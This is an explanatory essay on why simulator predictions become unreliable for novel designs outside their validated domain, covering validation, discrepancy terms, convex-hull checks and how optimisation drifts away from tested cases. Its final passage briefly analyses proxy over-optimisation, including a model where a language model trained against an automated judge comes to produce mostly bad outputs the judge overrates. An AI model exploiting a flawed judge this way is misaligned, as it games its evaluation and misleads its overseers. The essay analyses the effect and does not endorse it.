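# Novel Designs Outside a Simulator's Validated Domain

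## What a simulator's validated domain is and how a design leaves it

Engineers use computer simulators to predict how a design will behave before building it. A simulator takes a description of the design and its surroundings (shape, material, loads, temperature) and predicts quantities such as stress or drag force. Wings, car bodies and new molecules now go through many simulated trials for each physical one, because physical trials cost much more. Engineers have reason to trust a prediction when similar earlier predictions have been checked against measurements. A new design may be unlike any that were checked, but the simulator will usually still return a prediction.

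Some simulators solve physical equations, such as those for conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Others learn the link between input and output from data. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach deductive and the second inductive, and notes that a learned relationship need not be causal. Conservation of momentum still holds for a shape nobody has tried, but the cruder formulas in a physics-based simulator, for turbulence or material strength, may not. A learned model is not bound by physical laws unless its makers build them in. Its error bars also give weak protection. In a small regression test, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) found that no method it compared gave fully reliable uncertainty estimates when the model had to extrapolate.

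Many projects combine the two kinds. A surrogate is a fast model that engineers fit to the outputs of a slower simulator, or to measurements, so that a search can try thousands of designs in the time the slower simulator takes to run a few.

### Verification, validation and calibration

The engineer Patrick Roache summarized the difference between verification and validation as "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics" (quoted in Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003, *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*). For a program that predicts how far an aluminium bracket bends when it holds a pump to a wall, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which engineers do by running problems with known exact answers. Validation means checking that these are the right equations, which they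 do by loading real brackets in a testing machine and measuring how far the predictions miss.

They put verification first because errors can cancel. If a coarse grid makes the simulated bracket too stiff and a poor model of the bolts makes it too soft, the simulation may still reproduce the measured deflection. The same errors may not cancel for a different bracket.

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's free parameters until its output fits measurements. For example, engineers typically tune the stiffness of a bolted joint to vibration tests because they don't understand the local deformation well. Oberkampf and colleagues note that structural engineers have often called this tuning "model validation", and say it has worked well in practice. But a measurement used to set a parameter cannot also independently test the prediction, and they doubt that a tuned fit is a sound starting point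 for predictions far from the data.

For Oberkampf and colleagues, validation only establishes how much a model disagrees with experiment, and whether that is good enough for some purpose is a separate judgement. NASA's (2024) standard for models and simulations includes that judgement by defining the domain of validation as the region of inputs where results "compare favorably with the referent". The referent may even be a higher-fidelity model, meaning a slower simulator that represents more of the physics. Two teams can therefore both report a validated model when one has compared it with a test rig and the other with another simulator, although only the test rig comparison would count under Oberkampf and colleagues' definition.

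### The cloud of tested cases

A simulator's validated domain is the range of conditions covered by comparisons of its results with measurements. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a conversation published by NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, Oberkampf described each experiment as a point in a space with one dimension for each material property, geometric feature and load. The domain is the region these points span. For a case between the points, engineers run a new simulation and assume that its error is similar to the error at the neighbouring tests. Accuracy varies even within the domain, because an assumption such as "the part bends only slightly" holds better in some places than in others.

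The application domain is the range of conditions in which people intend to use the simulator. A prediction for conditions outside the validated domain is an extrapolation, and NAFEMS advises engineers to add extra uncertainty or run new experiments before they trust one. Jakeman and colleagues use a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland to show how much the domains can differ. Modellers might verify the model on simple idealised solutions, calibrate it to the glacier's surface velocity, validate it against the last decade of change at the line where the ice begins to float, and then use it to forecast the ice lost by 2100. At each step, the processes become more complex and there are fewer supporting data.

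In 2003 Oberkampf and colleagues held that the validated domain covers the application domain in the vast majority of engineering design. Their examples of partial overlap were the crash response of new car structures and the entry of probes into another planet's atmosphere. They saw no overlap for many high-consequence systems, because nobody can run closely related experiments. Twenty years later Oberkampf said that engineers extrapolate much more often than they think. Both remarks are an expert's impressions, not counts, and they suggest different answers to how often engineers extrapolate.

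Simulation software seldom marks the edge of its validated domain. NASA's standard distinguishes the domain of validation from the wider limits within which a program still produces results, and acknowledges that people may extrapolate between the two. The accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026) calls the boundary established by testing the "limits of operation" and describes accuracy beyond it as "indeterminate". An extrapolated prediction may turn out to be excellent, but nobody has evidence of that yet.

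### How one bracket gets out

Suppose a firm has validated its simulator on milled aluminium brackets 2 to 6 mm thick, at room temperature, under loads of 150 to 3,000 newtons.

A design can also leave the validated domain when its material changes, for example to 3D-printed plastic. Printed parts can be weaker across their layers than along them, and a simulator that assumes equal strength in all directions cannot represent this difference. *Lightweight Structure Design Under Force Location Uncertainty* (2018) reports that printed parts broke at different forces than the designers had planned for. Two possible causes were direction-dependent strength and the computer modelling of the part.

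A design can also leave the validated domain through an extreme parameter value. The same aluminium bracket on a 300 °C exhaust duct will slowly stretch under a constant load, an effect that room-temperature tests never exercised. A third way is through new geometry. Topology optimisation, in which a program decides where in a block the material should stay, tends to replace a solid plate with a web of slender bars, and tests on solid plates provide little evidence about how slender bars fail.

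The exit that is easiest to miss needs no unusual value at all. Let the arm of the bracket be a strut 200 mm long and 20 mm wide, free to pivot at both ends, which the load compresses. The simulator calculates only the stress, the load divided by the cross-section. Real struts can also buckle, at a load that Euler's formula gives as

P = π²EI/L², with I = wt³/12,

where E is the stiffness of the material (70 gigapascals for aluminium), L the length, w the width and t the thickness. Because thickness enters as a cube, a strut one third as thick buckles at one twenty-seventh of the load, while its stress only triples. A 6 mm arm buckles at about 6,200 newtons and a 2 mm arm at about 230.

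Suppose the firm tested its thick arms up to 3,000 newtons and its thin arms only up to 150. Nothing buckled, and the stress predictions were accurate. A designer then proposes a 2 mm arm for a load of 1,500 newtons. Both values lie inside the tested ranges. The simulated stress is 37.5 megapascals, far below the roughly 250 at which a common structural alloy starts to yield, so the design scores well. The real arm buckles at less than a sixth of its intended load. A check of each parameter against its own minimum and maximum would pass this design, even though no test combined an arm this thin with a load this high.

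An engineer can plot the tested cases and see how near a new one lies when there are only two parameters, but with twenty, even the idea of distance becomes doubtful. Oberkampf and colleagues describe judging this nearness as a topological question "applied to an ill-defined space".

### Two boundaries

When engineers use a surrogate in place of a slower simulator, a design can fall outside the data used to fit the surrogate, the conditions in which anyone has compared the simulator with measurements, or both. In a study of glider wings, the team guarded thoroughly against one of these problems but not the other.

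Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, ran 150,000 combinations of wing shape and flight condition through Tornado, a fast physics-based solver that represents a wing as a lattice of small vortices. They trained a surrogate of five neural networks on some of these runs and held out others to test it and set the width of its error intervals. Then they searched 16,384 new wing shapes. To keep the search near the training data, they computed each candidate's average distance to the 20 nearest training runs and rejected any wing that lay further out than 95 per cent of a held-out set. This rule alone excluded 2,966 shapes. They chose 20 wings from the remaining shapes that also met their limits on lift, stability and loads, before running Tornado on them at three speeds each.

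The surrogate was very accurate in those 60 final runs, with an average error of 0.0228 of the natural spread of each quantity. That was close to the 0.0223 on ordinary held-out runs and well under the 0.0595 on runs chosen for being extreme. In 58 of the 60 runs, all 14 quantities that mattered for the optimisation fell inside their predicted 95 per cent intervals. If the raw disagreement among the five networks had been used as the error bar, all 14 would have fallen inside it in only 10 runs. Both misses were in the drag coefficient at the lowest speed, where the wings fly at their steepest angle.

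All of this evidence concerns the surrogate's agreement with Tornado. Fath Lipaei and colleagues say that the 60 runs do not validate the solver against finer flow simulation, wind tunnels or flight. Tornado treats air as frictionless and assumes that the flow stays attached to the wing, so it omits skin friction and cannot represent stall. In earlier research, vortex-lattice methods such as Tornado agreed satisfactorily with experiments on lift and the drag that lift causes, in suitable conditions, but this study adds no measurements for these 20 wings.

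Tornado's drag figure leaves out much of the drag on a real glider. The lowest-drag wing carries an aircraft weighing 5,886 newtons with a Tornado drag of 27.15 newtons, a lift-to-drag ratio of about 217. The best sailplanes ever built reach roughly 70. Anyone who read "58 of 60" as a statement about gliders would therefore be badly misled. Fath Lipaei and colleagues do not present Tornado's figure as total drag, and they propose the wings as candidates for further analysis.

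Running the simulator more times does not extend its validated domain. Extra runs describe the solver's behaviour in more detail but do not change its assumptions, which is why the study treats "database volume and physical fidelity" as separate matters. Engineers can use runs that take little computation to fill any region they choose, including regions where nobody has measured anything. A design can therefore be well inside a surrogate's training data but outside the validated domain of the simulator that produced the data. If engineers fit the surrogate directly to measurements, its training data and validated domain cover nearly the same region, although they still need separate measurements to determine the size of its errors.

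### Three faults behind a high score

A design may score highly because it is good, or because the simulator is missing physics, uses too coarse a numerical grid, or relies on a calibrated value that no longer applies. The output looks the same in each case, but each error needs a different remedy.

Missing physics is a form of model-form error, which comes from the simulator's equations or assumptions and would remain even with perfect inputs and arithmetic. The buckling bracket is an example. *Design and Optimization of Conforming Lattice Structures* (2019) describes load tests on 3D-printed structures in which the compressed bars buckled, and notes that including buckling directly in topology optimisation is much more complicated. In *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018), designs with a fixed amount of material became less stiff as the required resistance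 to buckling increased. A search that scores designs on stiffness alone will therefore tend to select those that buckle sooner. A finer grid won't fix this; the engineer has to add the missing effect, or compare the design with a higher-fidelity model or an experiment.

Coarse resolution is a verification problem. The equations may be right, but the program solves them on cells or time steps too large for the design. Early topology optimisation often produced checkerboards of solid and empty squares, because the simplest four-cornered cells made that pattern appear stiffer than it was. Engineers can catch this kind of error without building anything, by halving the cell size and running the design again. They have to repeat the check for new shapes, since a grid fine enough for a 6 mm arm may be too coarse for a 0.5 mm rib.

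When a design is outside the simulator's calibration range, the equations and grid can both be sound while a parameter has a value fitted to a different part. For example, a joint stiffness tuned on aluminium brackets will be wrong for a printed plastic bracket that compresses under the bolt head. The evaluator can discover this only by finding out which measurements set the value, so NASA's standard recommends that engineers record the domain of calibration. A new measurement on a small sample may be enough to correct the value.

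Fixing one fault can also reveal another. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), an automated search first found solar panels that floated in mid-air. After the researchers fixed that fault, it found slivers too thin for the light calculation to register. Physical tests reveal the total error but can leave its cause unclear, as they did with the printed parts, where the error had two possible explanations.

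Fath Lipaei and colleagues give a reason to expect such faults especially in the designs a search selects, because optimisation favours designs whose errors make them look better than they are. For whoever has to approve a simulated design, this raises the questions of whether an evaluator can tell, before it is built, that the design has left the validated domain, and whether more capable designers, human or AI, move further from the tested cases than less capable ones.

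## What theory says about error where nothing was tested

Measurements show a simulator's error only at the conditions where they were taken. Suppose a firm loads its aluminium pump bracket at 20 °C and finds that it bends 0.4 mm more than the simulator predicted. The error at 300 °C could still be zero, 0.4 mm or 40 mm, and ten thousand more tests at 20 °C would not rule out any of these values.

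To get a bound, the firm has to add an assumption that connects the two temperatures. If it assumes that the error changes by at most 0.01 mm per degree, the error at 300 °C must lie between −2.4 and 3.2 mm. But nothing measured at 20 °C supports the figure of 0.01. Theories of extrapolation differ mainly in which assumption they add. Statistical methods usually assume that the error varies smoothly or follows a trend, while physical arguments rely on laws that hold at both conditions.

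### Giving the error its own term

In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to calibrate a simulator while admitting that it is wrong. Their model is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where z is a measurement taken at conditions x, η is the simulator's output, θ stands for the parameters that calibration adjusts, and ε is measurement noise. The term δ is the discrepancy, the gap between simulator and reality that remains even with the best parameter values. Nobody knows this function in advance, so they describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby conditions tend to have similar values.

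Many engineers leave δ out, and *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows the errors that result. In its example, a machine turns effort x into work. Without friction it would produce 0.65x, but losses reduce this to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The simulator models the output as a straight line, βx, and the engineer estimates β from data. As data accumulate at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate settles at 0.565 and its error bar shrinks toward zero, so the engineer becomes more certain of the wrong value. At an effort of 6, the calibrated simulator predicts 3.39 units of work and the machine delivers 3.00. At 20, it predicts 11.3 and the machine delivers 6.5.

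Adding the discrepancy term fixes part of this. In a 2014 study by O'Hagan and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir, predictions inside the range of the data became accurate and improved with more measurements, but more data did not help outside that range. The prediction at an effort of 6 was still acceptable, but predictions got worse at higher efforts. O'Hagan concludes that extrapolating far from the data with such a term does not work, because the intervals are wide and may still not be wide enough.

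Measurements reveal only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy, so an engineer can fit the machine's data with β = 0.65 and a large negative discrepancy, or with β = 0.565 and a small one. The two fits agree wherever there are data. Beyond the data, the discrepancy fades to zero under the Gaussian process, so one fit predicts 0.65x and the other 0.565x. The US National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) therefore advises engineers to treat parameters fitted to an inadequate model as tuning values rather than as estimates of physical constants.

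O'Hagan's remedy is to add more knowledge about the discrepancy. Friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow from there, so the engineer can require a discrepancy that starts at zero and then falls. This constraint should improve both the estimate of β and the extrapolation. But the engineer needs to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the range of the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

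### What the error bar contains far from a test

A small calculation shows how quickly a test loses its influence. Let the discrepancy have a spread (standard deviation) of s before any test, and let the covariance between its values at two conditions a distance d apart be s² exp(−d²/2L²). The length-scale L sets how far one must move before the error can become substantially different. After one exact test, the standard formula for updating a Gaussian gives the remaining spread at distance d as

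s √(1 − exp(−d²/L²)).

The best estimate of the error is the measured error multiplied by exp(−d²/2L²). For the bracket, suppose the engineers choose s = 0.5 mm and L = 50 °C, and the test at 20 °C finds an error of 0.4 mm.

| Temperature | Distance from test | Estimated error | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0 | 0.40 mm | 0 |
| 45 °C | L/2 | 0.35 mm | 0.24 mm (0.47s) |
| 70 °C | L | 0.24 mm | 0.40 mm (0.80s) |
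| 120 °C | 2L | 0.05 mm | 0.50 mm (0.99s) |
| 300 °C | 5.6L | 0.00 mm | 0.50 mm (1.00s) |

At 300 °C the correction has vanished, and the error bar is the 0.5 mm that the engineers chose before testing. If they had chosen L = 500 °C instead, the same test would give an estimated error of 0.34 mm and a spread of 0.26 mm. The error bar would be about half as wide, without any new data on hot aluminium.

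With many tests, engineers can estimate s and L from how the error varies among the tested conditions. They still have to assume that the error varies the same way elsewhere. That assumption would be wrong for this bracket, because the slow stretching of hot aluminium is practically absent at room temperature.

When engineers fit a Gaussian process surrogate to simulator runs, the same formula describes only the surrogate's error relative to the slower simulator.

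### Extending a trend in the measured error

In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) extrapolate the size of the error. At each tested condition, they run the simulator many times with inputs that vary as they did in the experiment, and plot the cumulative distribution of the results. They plot the measurements in the same way and take the area between the two curves as the model-form error, in the units of the predicted quantity. They then fit a regression line to these errors and extend it to the new condition. To allow for uncertainty in the extrapolated error, they add the upper half of a 95 per cent prediction interval, which widens with distance from the tests. They extend the prediction by this total on both sides.

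Roy and Oberkampf's example is a wind tunnel that accelerates air to eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and if it drops below 80 K it can condense and damage the models in the tunnel. A single simulation at the intended pressure of 20 megapascals gives 85.3 K, which looks safe. For the illustration, they invented test measurements at 7, 10 and 12 megapascals, which give errors of 3.10, 2.89 and 2.80 K. A line fitted to these errors gives 2.30 K at 20 megapascals, with an interval of ±0.97 K, so they use the upper end, 3.27 K. They also allow for 0.86 K of numerical error, for variation in the temperature of the supplied air, and for uncertainty in the tunnel's effective width. The chance that the air falls below 80 K is then between 0 and 25 per cent.

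This is much more informative than the bare 85.3 K, but it depends on the straight line. With only three tests, other curves fit too. A parabola through the same three points gives an error of 2.84 K at 20 megapascals, which the 3.27 K happens to cover, but a change in the physics could produce a larger one. At the tested pressures, Roy and Oberkampf could safely assume that the thin layer of air along the tunnel wall flows smoothly. At 20 megapascals it may be turbulent. They represent this by varying the effective width of the tunnel, but all three measured errors come from smooth flow, so the line can't account for any further error that turbulence might cause.

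Roy and Oberkampf write that anyone who extrapolates must "conceptually abandon the notion of assessment of model accuracy". The method requires tests that measured the same quantity the designer wants to predict, and it does not cover cases where most of the data come from distantly related systems.

Extrapolating to new shapes is also difficult because a regression needs a variable to extrapolate along. Pressure can serve as one, but no obvious variable connects a solid plate to a web of slender bars. *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions* (Romero, 2005) similarly argues that engineers can carry an accuracy requirement from the application back to the tests only if changing parameter values turns one case smoothly into the other. The usual differences in geometry and boundary conditions prevent this. Romero concluded that nobody can guarantee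 the accuracy of an extrapolated prediction or of its uncertainty band. A model that seldom needs recalibrating as conditions change should extrapolate better than one that often does, but Romero knew of no way to measure how often a model needs recalibrating.

### Trusted equations and local conditions

The main reason for optimism is that many simulators don't depend entirely on test data. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) note that a typical physics-based simulator combines highly reliable theory, such as the conservation laws, with embedded models that supply what the theory leaves open, such as how a material deforms under stress or how fast a chemical reaction runs. Engineers calibrate the embedded models, which are the likely source of error.

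An embedded model often depends on far fewer conditions than the whole design does. An engineer must specify a building's layout and loads to describe it, but the model of how its steel stretches depends on local variables, such as the temperature and the strain (the fractional change in length) at each point. A building unlike any other may still strain its steel only by amounts that a laboratory has tested many times. In that case, the simulator extrapolates to a new building without extrapolating its model of steel. The engineer can check this by running the simulation and looking for any place where the local conditions leave the tested range.

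Oliver and colleagues also move the discrepancy term into the embedded model. Kennedy and O'Hagan attach it to the measured quantity, which doesn't help a designer who needs a different quantity that nobody can measure. Inside the embedded model, the term affects both quantities through the trusted equations, so measurements of one can help estimate the error in the other.

The demonstration of the approach uses an invented system in which a mass bounces on a spring while a damper slows it down. Newton's second law is the trusted theory. In the embedded models, the spring force is proportional to displacement and the damping coefficient is constant. In the true system, the damper warms up as it works, which changes its damping. The modeller has noisy position readings for masses of 1 and 2 and must predict the top speed of a mass of 5.

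What the modeller may conclude depends on what they know about the damper:

- A modeller who trusts both embedded models gets a tight fit, but under the fitted model several of the calibration readings are almost impossible, with credibility scores of about one in a million or less. Oliver and colleagues reject this model.
- A modeller who knows that the damping model is wrong, but not why, can replace the constant with a range wide enough to cover the readings. There is no reason to expect the same range to suit a heavier mass.
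- A modeller who has noticed the damper getting warm can reason that a heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the damping should vary less. A range fitted to the lightest mass should then be more than wide enough. The readings support this, since the spread in damping needed to fit them fell from about 0.041 for a mass of 1 to 0.023 for a mass of 2.

The warm-damper prediction for a mass of 5 gave the true top speed a reasonable likelihood. The last two modellers have the same equations, data and statistical model, but only one has an explanation of the error, and that explanation is what justifies extrapolating. The demonstration is a single case, though, and its designers knew the explanation was true.

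The method can fail for real systems when the trusted theory is incomplete. The bracket that buckled would pass a check of local conditions, since its stress, strain and temperature are ordinary for aluminium. The simulator's error comes from ignoring sideways bending when it balances the forces. The check would catch the bracket on the exhaust duct, because its metal is at an untested temperature. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their process may miss an unrecognised phenomenon if the available tests are not sensitive to it.

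The National Research Council describes how researchers at the University of Texas centre where Oliver worked tried to apply this reasoning to the heat shield of a space capsule. Laboratories cannot reproduce the conditions of re-entry, so researchers cannot use them to measure how fast the shield wears away. They test the models of turbulence, radiation, gas chemistry and shield material separately, then use a smaller number of experiments that combine several of these phenomena. Data are scarcest for the combined experiments, so the tests are weakest for the models of how the phenomena affect each other.

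A predictor learned entirely from data has no trusted equations to justify using it on a new case. The argument from trusted equations can still apply when engineers embed a learned component in a physics-based simulator, such as a learned formula for turbulence inside the conservation equations. They must then check whether the component's training data covered the local conditions that the new design creates.

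### Familiar physics in unfamiliar designs

Engineers use dimensionless numbers to decide when two cases are physically alike. For flow around an object, the best known is the Reynolds number, which compares inertia with friction and equals the speed times the size divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity. If two objects have the same shape and Reynolds number, and no other effect matters, the same dimensionless equations describe both flows. One flow is then a scaled copy of the other, so engineers can test a small model in a wind tunnel in place of a full-size aircraft.

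The National Research Council uses a dropped ball to illustrate extrapolation. Researchers time a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball falling from heights of up to 60 metres, and want to predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. Both the ball and the height are new. But with typical sizes and weights and a drag coefficient of 0.5, the softball reaches a Reynolds number of about 180,000 at the ground, well within the tested range, since the basketball dropped from 60 metres reaches about 330,000. The softball may still differ from the tested balls in surface roughness relative to diameter, a second dimensionless number that affects drag.

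A design with a familiar shape can also fall outside a simulator's validated domain. When the Reynolds number of a smooth sphere passes roughly 300,000, the air next to its surface becomes turbulent and its drag coefficient falls by more than half. A simulator calibrated on slower spheres would badly overestimate the drag. The shape of Roy and Oberkampf's wind tunnel stays the same when the pressure rises from 12 to 20 megapascals, but the Reynolds number rises by two thirds, which may be enough to change the flow along the wall.

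For the bracket, the useful measure is the ratio of the load to the load at which the arm buckles. The firm's tests reached 0.48 for the 6 mm arm (3,000 newtons out of 6,200) and 0.65 for the 2 mm arm (150 out of 230). The 2 mm arm proposed for 1,500 newtons would have a ratio of 6.5, ten times the highest ratio tested. A lattice unlike anything the firm has made may still consist of bars that all stay below 0.65, in which case the joints are the main remaining concern.

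These ratios are useful only if the engineer has identified the relevant physics. For example, an engineer who doesn't know about buckling has no reason to calculate the buckling load. Nuclear engineers partly automate the comparison by computing how similarly two systems respond to errors in the same physical data.

### Inside or outside the data

When engineers lack such physical variables, they may use geometry to check whether a new case lies among the old ones. The usual definition counts a prediction as interpolation if the new case falls inside the convex hull of the data, and as extrapolation if it falls outside. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

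Even in two dimensions, being inside the hull guarantees little. On a plot of thickness against load, the hull of the firm's tests excludes the 2 mm arm under 1,500 newtons, which improves on checking each range separately. But it includes a 3 mm arm under 850 newtons, which buckles at about 777 newtons. This happens because the buckling load grows with the cube of the thickness, while the edge of the hull is a straight line.

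In many dimensions the hull has the opposite problem and excludes nearly everything. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points scattered uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

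Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues examined random subsets of the 512 features that an image-recognition network computes for each picture. With 10 features, 90 per cent of new images from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of about a million training images. The share dropped to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30. Since networks of this kind recognise new images very well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

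Engineers often also have very few tests. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when there are more dimensions than data points, a new point will almost never fall inside the hull, so checking whether it does is useless. A firm with 15 physical tests of a part described by 20 parameters is in this position. Chemists do use the hull as a screening rule when they have many molecules and few descriptors.

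Distance from the data can still matter. A yes-or-no answer to whether a case lies outside the data ignores how far outside it is. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that image classifiers extrapolate, even with 64 features, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited". Engineers can also measure position in a few variables that govern the error, such as strain, temperature or the buckling ratio, instead of in every number that describes the shape. With two or three such variables, a few dozen tests can fill a region, and it is then informative to know that a case lies outside it.

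A third reply is that Balestriero and colleagues' new images came from the same collections as the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary, so even an ordinary new sample from the same source tends to fall outside the hull. Good performance on such samples is evidence about typical cases just beyond the data. A design that a search picked from thousands for its high simulated score is not a typical case, so the image results don't show that the simulator is accurate for it.

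## Why optimised designs move away from the tested cases, in theory

An engineer who picks designs by their simulated score changes which designs the simulator is used on. Suppose a firm has tested 1,000 of its ordinary brackets and found the simulator accurate. If it then uses a search program to find the lightest bracket that passes in simulation, the program may return one with much thinner arms than most of those tested. The average error over the ordinary brackets is poor evidence of how accurate the simulator is for this new one.

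An engineer measures some designs, fits a model to the results, and uses the model to choose new designs, while the real link between a design and its performance stays the same. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. The equations of a physics-based simulator don't come from the tests, but its scores still guide the choice of designs, so the same kind of shift occurs.

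### Novelty requires extrapolation

Fannjiang and Listgarten's *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) describes the resulting dilemma for engineers who design proteins with learned models. If they trust a model too much when it extrapolates, their designs will probably be useless, but if they never extrapolate, they can't find anything new. A protein that outperforms every measured one has a property value nobody has observed, so the search for it has to leave the training data, where the model is least trustworthy.

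How serious this is depends on what the engineer wants. Some only need a new sequence with a familiar function, for example to avoid a patent. Others want a new property value, which could be a modest change, such as a protein that melts at a temperature one degree higher, or a radical one, such as an enzyme for a reaction that no known protein catalyses. Fannjiang and Listgarten think machine learning may already be close to reliable for the modest goals, but not for the radical ones.

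When engineers train the model, they don't yet know which designs it will need to be accurate for, because they will use the model to help choose those designs. They can give more weight to the measurements that most resemble the new designs, but as those designs move further from the tested cases, most of the weight falls on fewer measurements.

### The simplest case

A one-dimensional example shows how fast this happens. Describe each design by a single number x, such as the slenderness of a bracket's arm, scaled so that the tested designs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Let the simulated score equal x, because thinner arms save weight. The designer multiplies the probability of each design by exp(λx), where λ is the optimisation pressure. Then

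exp(−x²/2) × exp(λx) = exp(λ²/2) × exp(−(x − λ)²/2).

The factor exp(λ²/2) is the same for every design, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The designs then follow a normal distribution with mean λ and standard deviation 1, so the whole distribution has moved outward by λ.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much a distribution has changed. It is the average, over the new designs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. Here that logarithm is λx − λ²/2, and the mean of x over the new designs is λ, so the divergence is λ²/2.

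To estimate the average error on the new designs from the old tests, an engineer can weight each test by the same probability ratio. At λ = 2, a test at x = 0 gets a weight of 0.14 and a test at x = 3 gets 55, so a few extreme tests dominate the estimate. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives the effective number of tests as the actual number divided by χ² + 1, where χ² is another measure of divergence. Here χ² + 1 is the average squared weight over the old designs, which equals exp(λ²), so a thousand tests give an effective number of about 1,000 × exp(−λ²).

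| λ | Mean of new designs | Divergence | Worth of 1,000 tests | New designs beyond x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 368 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 16% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.12 | 50% |

Suppose arms buckle beyond x = 3 and the simulator doesn't model buckling. Only about one of the 1,000 tests would reveal the problem, and the firm might blame a faulty sample. At λ = 3, half the new designs would buckle.

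A worth of 0.12 tests means that the firm would need about 8,100 old tests to match one test of a new design. This measure is harsh because rare, very large weights dominate it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that the number of tests needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives only about 90 tests at λ = 3. But that figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and even 1,000 old tests would include only one or two designs beyond x = 3.

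The calculation depends on three assumptions. First, the score improves away from the centre of the tests. If the best score were at the centre, the same reweighting would pull designs inward. Second, the tests resemble ordinary past designs. A thousand tests spread evenly from −1 to 7 would have an effective sample size of about 443 at λ = 3. Third, the engineer uses no knowledge of how the error at one x relates to the error at another, such as physical arguments that can justify extrapolation.

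No other search method could reach the same average score with less movement. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that, if very high scores are no more common than in a normal distribution, the average gain in score is at most √(2σ²D), where D is the divergence and σ is the spread of the original scores. In this example σ is 1, so a gain of λ needs a divergence of at least λ²/2, which is exactly the amount exponential reweighting uses.

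The designer cares about real performance, though, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a minimum for its improvement. If score and real performance have a correlation of r among the original designs, the real gain is at least

(1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. For r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain in the bracket example peaks at about 0.48 near λ = 1 and reaches zero near λ = 1.65. Designs beyond that point may still be good, but the correlation among tested designs no longer guarantees any improvement.

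### Picking the best of n

Many searches generate n designs, simulate them all and keep the one with the highest score. If the candidates come from the same distribution as the tested designs and no two scores tie, the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Mroueh also gives the corresponding χ², (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), from which the worth of the old tests follows. The average scores below are for the normal distribution used above, but the other columns depend only on n.

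| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Divergence | Worth of 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 190 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 2 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates makes the old tests about a tenth as useful, while the average score rises much more slowly. A designer who proposes stranger shapes than the firm has tested moves the candidates further from the tested cases, even before selection begins.

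The formula can greatly exaggerate the movement when there are few possible designs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper limit, and that it is nearly exact when each possible outcome is rare enough for repeats to be unlikely. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other, as when a firm chooses between two catalogue brackets. Drawing more samples only brings the probability of choosing the better one closer to 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

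The movement of optimised designs away from the tested cases is different from the overestimate that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, which also happens inside the validated domain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this difference to the one between extrapolation and interpolation.

### Four kinds of capability

A more capable designer may search more effectively, have more freedom to represent new shapes, or know more about the simulator's weak points or about real physics. These abilities can have opposite effects.

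Search strength corresponds to λ or n. A strong search can find a simulator's rare errors without information about where they are, because it keeps whatever scores well. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which developers train a language model against an automated judge. Good outputs are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge scores the bad ones higher. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad and the judge scores it one point above a good one. The judge looks accurate on typical outputs, but exponential reweighting at a pressure of 10 makes 96 per cent of outputs bad.

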